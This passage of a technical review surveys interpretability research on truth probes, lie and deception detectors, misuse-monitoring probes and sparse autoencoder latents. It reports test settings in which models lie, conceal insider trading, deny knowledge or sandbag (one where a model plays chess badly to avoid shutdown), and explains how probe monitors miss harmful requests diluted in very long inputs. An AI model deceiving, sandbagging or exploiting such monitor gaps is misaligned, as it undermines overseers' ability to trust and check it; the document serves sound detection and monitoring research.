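In a further experiment, they used LEACE to erase one type of truth and then trained new probes on every type. Probes for the other types still performed almost perfectly on their own data. This can happen even when the encodings overlap heavily, so it doesn't show that they are separate. If two directions have a cosine of 0.9, removing one leaves 44 per cent of the other's length, which is enough for near-perfect detection when the activations have little noise.

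Transfer after the erasure is more informative. The new probes still worked on some other types but failed on others, and which ones failed depended on the type erased. This unevenness suggests that particular groups of truth types share additional structure. If all types shared one core, each had its own unrelated part, and every pair of directions had the same cosine ρ, removing one direction would leave every remaining pair with a cosine of ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.47 for ρ = 0.9. Transfer would then weaken by similar amounts across all the remaining types.

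Ying and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model that divides the activation space into parts used by different groups of domains. It assigned most capacity to parts shared by three to six domains. However, the model penalises total capacity, which favours one shared part over a separate part for each domain. The fit is therefore weaker evidence against encodings specific to one domain than the uneven transfer is for partial sharing.

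### Chat training and steering

Probes for factual truth transferred less well to sycophancy in the chat models than in the base models, which suggests that chat training made the encodings of the two less similar. In the Qwen models, this difference appeared only when Ying and colleagues regularized the probes more strongly. They suggest that this change in encoding may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Both the encoding and the behaviour differ between the base and chat models, but the comparison does not show whether one causes the other.

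They tested how the directions affect the output of Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as two people's names, and subtracted the wrong answer's log probability from the correct answer's. They then added a truth direction at layer 15 and measured the difference again. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7 per cent.

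The changes were larger when the model already strongly preferred the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11. Steering had little effect when it preferred the wrong answer. The helpful directions worked mainly by making wrong answers less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. The questions tested factual knowledge. Most of the specific directions had come from factual knowledge too, but the general direction had also been fitted to sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The experiment therefore shows a mismatch between this general direction and factual recall, but it does not rule out a shared direction that could improve the answers.

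Ying and colleagues also note that their datasets do not cover every type of truth, their methods find only linear structure, and their study of chat training centres on sycophancy. The steering effects were also modest, changing the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

### One shared realization or a sum of several

A probe trained jointly on several kinds of truth can score well on all of them even if they share no direction in the network. Suppose a network encodes ten kinds along ten orthogonal directions, with average scores of +1 and −1 for the two classes and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A probe along the normalised sum of the ten directions separates the classes of each kind by 2/√10, or 0.63, so its AUROC on every kind is Φ(0.63/0.28), or about 0.99. On an eleventh kind, encoded orthogonally to the rest, its AUROC would be 0.5. Ying and colleagues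 trained their joint probe on ten kinds of data, so either a shared direction or a sum of separate directions could explain its high scores on those same kinds.

There is better evidence of a shared encoding for ordinary statements. Probes trained on one of the five types of truth worked on the other four, which a sum of unrelated encodings cannot explain. Cho and colleagues' joint probes also worked on question sets they were not trained on, at least in the larger chat models. However, their average left out HaluEval, where transfer from TruthfulQA had failed most clearly.

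*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a network could come to share a truth signal across different kinds of statement. The paper trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict the text that followed. A large model could use one signal for many kinds of statement for the same reason. That signal could reflect the model's own judgement of a statement rather than objective truth, since either could help with prediction.

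No comparable evidence supports a shared realization for sycophantic lying. Probes trained only on factual truth reached about 0.6 on it in the Llama chat models, which is consistent with a small common component. The direction that performed well had to be trained on examples of sycophancy, and it harmed factual answers. Until a probe trained without such examples detects sycophancy well, the joint direction is better described as a sum, perhaps with a small shared part.

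Part of the joint probe's success may instead come from a direction for compliance shared by ordinary and expectation-inverted lying. In most of the ordinary data, the user asks for a fact, so a false reply does not do what the user asked. In expectation-inverted lying, the user asks for dishonesty, so the true reply is the one that does not comply, and it is labelled as a lie. A detector of non-compliance would therefore classify both kinds of lying correctly, and von Klinski and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes respond strongly to compliance. Testing the joint probe on correct answers that break an instruction, such as the sum in the wrong brackets, would show how much of its success depends on compliance.

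## Lie detectors and misuse monitors on unfamiliar cases

A lie detector is most useful on lies that nobody anticipated, so its makers have to train it on one kind of material and hope that it works on another. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this with a linear probe and very simple training data. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, which resembles the one Bajwa and Poesio used for deception. Each short fact appears after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and again after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to identify which instruction came before the fact, using the activations on all but the fact's last five tokens.

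Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then applied the probe to responses in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging). Its AUROCs were above 0.96. This suggests that instructed pretence and strategic concealment share some direction, but it doesn't show what that direction represents. It might represent playing a part, for example, which an instruction to be deceptive also tells the model to do.

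Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and that Parrack and colleagues later found it flagging fiction and harmless role-play. An AUROC for insider trading can't reveal these false alarms, because it compares deceptive and honest responses within one scenario.

### Liars' Bench and false denials of knowledge

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lie. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, describe it as 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, in seven datasets. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, explain four of the datasets:

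- **Convincing game:** the model follows an instruction to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- **Gender secret:** a model fine-tuned to keep the user's gender secret denies knowing it.
- **Harm-pressure choice:** the model picks a wrong answer to a question about biosecurity or cybersecurity when the context is harmful.
- **Harm-pressure knowledge report:** the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show that it does.

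The benchmark sets each probe's threshold so that the probe flags 1 per cent of replies to ordinary instructions. At that threshold, probes trained on instruction pairs did little better than guessing on most of the datasets. On the false denials of knowledge, the probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12, which means it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than the false denials.

Moustafa and colleagues found the same reversal in Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. One of their probes reads the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a prefilled "No". At two-thirds of the model's depth, it scored 0.12 on the false denials. A probe trained at the same token on half of the false denials scored 0.95 on the other half. They infer that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials in opposite ways.

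A simpler explanation is the wording of the replies. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. A rule that labels every denial a lie therefore catches 89.9 per cent of the lies and wrongly flags 6.8 per cent of the honest answers. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is (1 + 0.899 − 0.068) / 2, or 0.916. A probe that gave denials low scores for any reason would get 1 − 0.916, or 0.084, even if it did not represent lies at all.

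The layer also made a large difference. An instruction-pair probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained at layer 20 scored 0.109 on the false denials, and one trained the same way at layer 40 scored 0.936. The higher score does not show that the benchmark had simply used the wrong layer, because when they scored the dataset with 1,000 random directions at layer 40, the top 2.5 per cent reached 0.926 or more. The layer-40 probe also flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

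To remove the clue in the wording, they compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer." This was a lie in 78 cases and honest in 112. They also built a direction for knowledge, using 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded private details. They added the same denials after every question and took the difference of means between the two groups. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies, above 0.733, the cutoff for the top 2.5 per cent of random directions. Three directions that contrast deceptive with honest role-play scored 0.71 to 0.72, within the random range.

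This could be evidence for a second realization, since false denials seem to leave a trace along a direction for knowledge but not along directions for deceptive role-play. However, the ordinary instruction-pair probe at layer 40 scored 0.779, about as well as the knowledge direction, so it also picked up the trace. The lies and the honest denials also answer different questions, so a difference in topic could explain both scores. Among other models, the knowledge direction clearly beat random directions in Mistral, barely beat them in Qwen and failed to beat them in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

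### Instructions, pressure and personas

Natarajan and colleagues found a similar failure on MASK, a benchmark that records what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. With the original instruction pair, their probe for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.374 on facts the model knew. They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7 per cent for the choice among three layers and 2.5 per cent for the choice of training facts.

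The researchers then tried instruction pairs for 16 types of deception. A pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on MASK to 0.697, and the best pair for sandbagging raised the AUROC on that task from 0.518 to 0.657. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because they ran every pair on each test set and reported the best result.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should train separate probes for separate threats. Probes trained on examples from the test scenarios themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, so the layer they used did contain good directions. But their results don't show that each type of deception has its own direction. Six of the instruction pairs, including those for white lies, evasion and forgery, produced probes whose scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. A probe trained on all the pairs together would test more directly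 whether one direction can serve for all of them.

von Klinski and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a better choice of direction can be enough. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the default assistant and half from 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count a false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant says, even when it fits the persona. In the first test, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the default prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, they placed both answers after the persona prompt.

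| Probe for Llama 3.3 70B | Different prompts | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Trained on role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Trained to read the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Trained on simple facts, some with an instruction to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the last row to separate truth from compliance. Its training data contained no personas, yet a single direction at a single site ranked the persona answers almost perfectly. The failures in the other rows can therefore be explained without assuming that the model represents falsehood separately during role-play. However, some correlates probably remain undiscovered. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the researchers' tests for known correlates but scored only 0.171 when both answers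 followed the persona prompt.

Lies told on instruction may not resemble lies that a model tells unprompted. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B, using scenarios that either ordered the model to deceive or only gave it an incentive. A probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.981 on new spontaneous lies and 0.999 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones. One direction can therefore rank both kinds almost perfectly, but training on instructed lies finds a direction that works less well on spontaneous lies.

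Classifiers that also had to identify the type of deception transferred much worse. Trained on instructed examples, they recognised only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of omissions, but 99.5 per cent of honest replies. They labelled most replies honest, possibly because the scores had shifted rather than because the signal was missing.

The similarity between the directions for instructed and spontaneous fabrication also depended on token position. Their cosine was 0.52 over the tokens of the reply, but only 0.05 at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began. Adding either prompt direction still made the model fabricate more in the spontaneous scenarios, so the two could be separate realizations at that position. But a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception there (AUROC 0.604), and a direction estimated from such a weak signal would be noisy, which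 would also lower the cosine.

### Fine-tuned lie detectors

A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, so a more flexible detector might do better on new kinds of lie. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors by fine-tuning whole language models to read a transcript, rather than activations, and answer whether the assistant had lied.

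They used 12 settings designed to make models lie. In one, a system prompt warns the model that it will be shut down if it plays chess too well, and the model then picks a bad move and defends it. In another, a star marks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model picks that answer and explains its choice without mentioning the star. The full collection has about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

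Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Gemma 3 family on half of the lie types and tested them on the other half. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the new types, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 on its own transcripts with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning.

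Transfer followed surface similarity. Detectors trained on denials of one ability also recognised deliberate failures at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

1. The model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the star example, the process that writes the explanation may have no information that the star mattered, so the explanation would be a plausible guess and not a concealed truth.
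2. Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it because of how the user framed the question, without any plan to mislead.
3. The context may change what the model believes. A model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs while it plays the part, in which case the contradiction with its earlier answer is not a lie.

Under the second and third explanations, the labels may be wrong. A GPT-5 judge with full information about each case changed about 25 per cent of the original labels, and 46 per cent of those for one form of sycophancy. If a quarter of the labels in a balanced test were wrong at random, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only 0.75. The score of 0.95 on familiar types makes random errors on that scale unlikely, because a detector can't learn to predict them. Errors that follow a pattern within each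 setting are more worrying, because a detector could learn the pattern, score well in that setting and fail in the others.

We therefore can't tell from the study whether different lies take different forms inside a model. Its results suggest that the restriction to linear scores isn't the main reason lie detectors transfer badly, since fine-tuned models don't have that restriction and transferred about as badly.

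### More varied training data

Several of these studies tried to close the gap by training probes on more varied data, with mixed results. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a clear success in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores collapsed when the style of the text changed. After Kumar added examples in other styles to the training data, probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not been trained on. Larger models had seemed harder to probe, but the new training data restored performance at both 4 and 27 billion parameters, so Kumar attributes that pattern to the narrow original training data.

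Kumar also rejects the hypothesis that deception has a single linear direction, because one dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the network represents deception in several forms, because a linear classifier in five dimensions still scores activations along one direction, a weighted sum of the five. With such a classifier, the result would mean that the most prominent direction is not the best one. The recovery on unseen styles also suggests that the direction was badly chosen.

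Mixing types of lie did not work as well as mixing styles. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, separately and together, and the full mixture was not the best choice on any of their four test sets. Hopkins and colleagues likewise found that combining datasets did not improve detection of new lie types. Combining datasets did help in Al Zami and colleagues' tests, where probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, and probes trained on all but one averaged 0.850 on the one left out.

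These results are compatible if variety helps mainly by breaking the link between deception and other features that accompany it in the training data. Adding new styles breaks the link between deception and one style, and the questions that von Klinski and colleagues added break the link between truth and compliance. A set of omissions in the same format as the fabrications may leave such links intact. This remains a hypothesis because no study has yet compared the two kinds of variety directly.

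### Selecting principal components

Another remedy keeps the same training examples but restricts the directions the probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other deception datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They reduced the activations to their top 100 principal components and looked for a small subset of those components that would let a probe transfer to the other datasets.

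Removing a probe's style component can help it detect deception in new data. Suppose that deceptive replies differ from honest ones by (2, 1) on average in the training data, where the first component tracks style and the second tracks deception. The difference-of-means probe is then (2, 1). Suppose also that the style difference changes sign in the new data, where the average difference is (−1, 1). The probe's scores there differ by 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, so deceptive replies score lower than honest ones on average. Without the first component, the probe is (0, 1) and the difference is +1, so deceptive replies score higher.

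To find out how much such a choice could help, Yoo and Skapars first selected components using labelled examples from the new dataset, adding one at a time, whichever most improved the AUROC. They still took the probe's weights only from the role-play data, and they tested the result on examples they had not used for the selection. On average, between 8 and 15 components were enough.

To make the method practical, the researchers had to choose components without labels from the new data. They had a language model describe each component from the training examples with the highest and lowest values on it. The model then rated how likely each component was to matter in other situations, and the researchers kept the 19 that got the top rating twice.

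| Test data | All dimensions | 19 components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that conceal insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the third dataset, in which the model has to confirm or deny its insider trading, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

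This remedy distinguishes between the two explanations more clearly than the others do. The role-play labels alone determined the weights, so the probe could not have learned a new encoding from the target data. Its high scores mean that the training data already contained a direction that worked for both datasets, and that ordinary training had put too much weight on other directions. The result supports what Ying and colleagues say about truth probes, that poor transfer does not rule out a shared direction. The shared direction might still track something that accompanies deception in both datasets, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether removing that direction changes the model's behaviour.

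### A probe for high-stakes conversations

Detectors for other concepts have sometimes transferred well. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, while the test data came from six outside collections, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and requests to use software tools.

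The best probes did about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that were prompted or fine-tuned for the task, while using roughly a millionth of the computation. Adding as few as 32 examples from the intended setting noticeably improved the probes.

A probe with a high AUROC still makes many errors at a strict threshold. With thresholds set to flag 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55 per cent. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and also flag 999 low-stakes ones. McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more compute.

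The choice of concept may explain part of the success. The text of a conversation usually shows whether it is high-stakes, whereas a false denial of knowledge can use the same words as an honest one. But visible clues can also mislead a probe. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and the form of an instruction, and that simple classifiers based on counts of short word sequences performed about as well. McKenzie and colleagues had tried to prevent such reliance on individual words by removing training examples that a word-count classifier could label.

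This result is evidence that one direction can detect a concept across very different inputs. It doesn't show that the model represents "high-stakes" in only one way, because nobody has checked whether the examples the probe missed use another representation. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so some of the probe's agreement with the test labels may reflect how GPT-4o classifies stakes.

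### Token pooling and long inputs

A detector that uses a good direction can still fail on a new kind of input because of its pooling rule, which combines the scores of the tokens. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results with rules that use every token, such as the mean, and consistently poor results with the last token alone. In their data, evidence of high stakes was usually spread over the whole conversation.

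In a long input, the evidence may occupy only a small part of the text. If m of n tokens belong to a harmful request and have a score of s, and all the others have a score of b, the mean is

mean score = b + (m/n)(s − b).

Suppose that each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 4, that all other tokens score −1, and that the monitor raises an alarm when the mean score is above 0. In a prompt of 400 tokens, the mean is −1 + 0.25 × 5 = 0.25, so the monitor raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is −0.999. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the request raises the mean by less than 0.001, far less than the expected variation between harmless texts.

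An attention probe replaces the mean with a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but a long enough prompt still dilutes the request. If each token of the request gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request accounts for 98 per cent of the total weight in the short prompt but only 1.6 per cent in the long one, where the score is −0.92.

Using the highest token score prevents dilution but makes false alarms more likely as the text grows. If one ordinary token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by chance, a harmless prompt of 400 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.4 per cent of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens almost always does.

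In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found both problems in Gemini 2.5 Flash probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short inputs only. To test the probes on long inputs, they embedded requests in collections of code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
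|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, scored by the maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The windowed probe averages the scores in each run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. In the example above, with equal weights, a stray ordinary token scoring 4 would be averaged with nine others at −1, giving −0.5, which is below the threshold. A window inside the harmful request would still score 4.

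Probes trained on short inputs recognised the attacks in long ones once the pooling rule stopped diluting the signal. Their earlier failure on long inputs is therefore not evidence that the network encodes the concept in a second way, or that the probe's direction was badly chosen. A low score from a mean-pooled probe can't show that a network encodes a concept differently in long texts unless someone also examines the scores of individual tokens. Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

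## Sparse autoencoder latents as concept detectors

Probes and fine-tuned detectors learn a concept from labelled examples, so their gaps often come from what those examples left out. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, a large set of directions that recur in a network's activations. Researchers then work out which concept, if any, each direction tracks. They don't have to choose training examples for every concept, but the resulting detectors have different gaps.

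### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers h, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from h. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, give the standard equations:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The W's are matrices of weights and the b's are constants. Each number in h is the value of one latent, and the latent is active if its value is above zero. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most latents are inactive on any one input. Each column of W_D is the direction of one latent. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a constant plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by that latent's value. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

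loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ h.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latents' values. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The directions all have length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every value and lengthening the directions to compensate.

A TopK SAE limits the number of active latents by keeping only the k with the highest scores, instead of using a penalty. Dictionaries range from a few thousand latents to a million or more, and typically 20 to 200 are active at one token. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents and has no term for concepts, so a latent tracks a concept only if doing so helps with reconstruction.

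### From activating texts to a label

To label a latent, researchers collect texts that activate it and look for what they have in common. Karvonen and colleagues automate this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The model reads texts with the activating tokens marked and writes a description of the latent. A second copy receives the description and 14 unmarked texts, 4 that activated the latent and 10 sampled at random. The second copy predicts which texts activate the latent, and its accuracy is the latent's interpretability score.

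This procedure mainly checks precision, the share of a latent's activations that are true cases of the concept. If a latent labelled "harmful requests" were also active on recipes, the judge would wrongly predict no activation on them, and the score would fall.

This score is a poor measure of sensitivity, the share of true cases on which the latent is active. Suppose the latent misses half of all harmful requests, and these missed requests make up one text in 1,000. Ten random texts then have about a 1 per cent chance of including one. In the other 99 per cent of tests, the judge can get all 14 texts right. When a missed request does appear, the score falls only to 13/14, or 0.93.

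### Feature absorption in ten words

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a systematic reason why SAE latents miss some instances of the concepts they seem to detect. They studied the first letters of words, where the correct label is never in doubt. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead.

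They call this feature absorption and attribute it to the sparsity penalty. Take ten words that start with S: sand, seven, short, silver, skin, snake, song, spoon, stone and sugar. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" along a unit vector s. The SAE has a general latent for s and specific latents for "short" and "snake", whose own meanings lie along unit vectors at right angles to s and to each other. The activation for "short" is then s plus the vector for "short", and the activation for "sand" is just s if we ignore everything else about the word. Two dictionaries can rebuild all ten activations perfectly:

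| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "short" latent | "short" | "short" plus s, scaled to length 1 |
| Latent values on "sand" | S: 1 | S: 1 |
| Latent values on "short" | S: 1, "short": 1 | S: 0, "short": 1.41 |
| Sum of values over the ten words | 12 | 10.83 |
| Recall of the S latent | 10/10 | 8/10 |

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the penalty is lower with absorption, so training favours it. The encoder of the S latent acquires negative weights on the vectors for "short" and "snake", which cancel its positive weight on s. The latent therefore misses those words, and its recall is 80 per cent. Every word that still activates it starts with S, so its precision is 100 per cent and anyone reading its activating texts would label it with confidence.

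Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a similar simplified case and produced it in a small simulation with four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean latent for each. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two features. Superposition cannot explain the result because the features were at right angles.

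Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent still activated when the specific feature was present, but typically at about 0.2 instead of 1.

A strong penalty can have the reverse effect and eliminate the specific detectors. Suppose k specific concepts of one family are present at once, each adds a component of length α at right angles to the rest, and every active latent adds λ to the loss. Using k specific latents adds kλ. Using one general latent adds only λ but leaves a squared error of kα². The general latent therefore gives a lower loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1), which matches the transition point in *HiPACE* (2026). For three concepts with α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.375. *HiPACE* calls this absorption too, although here the specific concepts lose their latents.

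### Splitting and two measures of absorption

Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which several latents each detect a recognisable part of a concept. In an SAE for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". A researcher who finds both can combine them to recover the whole concept.

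To find such groups, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a latent as part of a split if adding it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The F1 score is 0.89 for the S latent in the ten-word example and was 0.81 for the real S latent.

Absorbed cases are harder to recover because they are scattered among latents that seem to represent other things. The "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main S latent's cosine, so a search for similar directions could easily miss it. But its activation on "short" was about five times the main latent's usual activation, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

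Single latents are also imperfect detectors of concepts other than spelling. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared latents with labelled attributes of birds in photographs. In all four SAE designs, groups of latents matched the attributes better than single latents did, which could reflect splitting, absorption or both. Few of the birds have purple underparts, and the paper suggests that the SAE had too few examples to learn a dedicated latent for them.

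The original measure of absorption counts a token when a probe identifies its first letter correctly, all the main latents for that letter are inactive, and one other latent aligned with the probe has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling when removed. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. Their measure misses partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to another token position, so removing a latent at the original position has little effect.

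Karvonen and colleagues replaced the removal step with a calculation that works at any layer. A latent's contribution to the concept is its value multiplied by the cosine between its direction and the probe's. If M is the total contribution of the main latents and A that of the absorbing ones, then

absorption score = A / (A + M).

They average this over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. In the ten-word example, "short" and "snake" score 1 and the other words 0, for an average of 0.2. If the S latent still contributed 0.22 on "short" and the specific latent 0.78, the original measure would show no absorption for that word, while the newer one would give 0.78.

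Using this score, Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption increased with dictionary size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. These train nested sets of latents, and each set has to reconstruct the activation on its own. If a small set has no specific latent for "short", its general latent still has to represent that word.

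Interpretability scores, by contrast, generally rose with dictionary size, so a researcher who chose the dictionary with the best labels would tend to choose one with more absorption.

### Testing sensitivity with generated texts

Both absorption measures need a labelled concept, which most latents do not have. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that needs neither labels nor a description of the latent:

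1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the latent.
2. Ask GPT-4.1-mini, another OpenAI model, to write ten similar texts.
3. Run the new texts through the network and the SAE.
4. Compute the share of the new texts that activate the latent.

One study sampled 10,000 latents from an SAE with about a million, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and kept 2,061 after filtering. Most had high sensitivity. However, of the 1,347 well-labelled latents (those with an interpretability score of at least 0.9), 82, or about 6 per cent, were active on half or fewer of the new texts that should have activated them, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer.

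A latent could also fail this test because the new texts were poor imitations. Tian and colleagues checked this with raters who did not know where each text came from. The raters judged 79 per cent of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its activating texts, compared with 83 per cent of 24 real activating texts. The samples were small and one co-author helped with the rating, but the raters called only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated, so poor imitations explain few of the failures.

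Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The same trend appeared in all seven designs from *SAEBench*, including Matryoshka. These averages are hard to generalise because Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating texts in two million tokens, and those that often became inactive when the text was shortened. This removed 51 per cent of latents from the smaller dictionaries and 79 per cent from the largest. The remaining latents activated more often than average and were probably simpler. Among them, sensitivity hardly depended on frequency, and the trend with size persisted after the researchers controlled for frequency, but the test can't show how the excluded latents behave.

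High sensitivity on this test also does not show that a latent covers the whole concept in its label. Suppose a latent labelled "mathematics" is never active on algebra because a more specific latent has absorbed those cases. None of the 15 example texts will then contain algebra. GPT-4.1-mini may write ten texts about geometry and calculus, and the mathematics latent may be active on all of them. The generated texts have the same gaps as the examples, just as a probe's test set has the same gaps as its training set when the two come from a random split.

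### Gaps in the network and gaps in the dictionary

An inactive latent could mean that the network encodes the concept differently in that case, or that the SAE represents the same encoding with other latents. For "short", the evidence supports the second explanation. Chanin and colleagues found that removing the "short" latent's contribution sharply reduced Gemma's preference for the letter S, but removing only the part of that contribution outside the S direction had no significant effect. The network was therefore using the usual S direction on "short", although the S latent was inactive.

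The limit on active latents can also switch a latent off when the network's activation has barely changed. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the two highest-scoring latents, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. If rewording the text changes these scores to 5.0, 3.0 and 3.1, the latent that was in second place drops from 3.1 to zero. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in SAEs for GPT-2. Latents closest to the cutoff became inactive after a paraphrase 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for those farthest from it.

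SAEs can also be trained to keep latents ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes. This training raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts. GPT-2 had not changed, so at least the misses that the training eliminated were due to the SAE.

Two studies disagree about how SAE size affects sensitivity. Huang and colleagues varied dictionary size (the number of latents) separately from the number of latents allowed to be active. The sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of active latents rose from 32 to 128, and hardly changed with dictionary size. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as dictionary size grew and rose with the number of active latents. Huang and colleagues used much smaller dictionaries, with at most 12,288 latents, and a different test, which may explain the disagreement.

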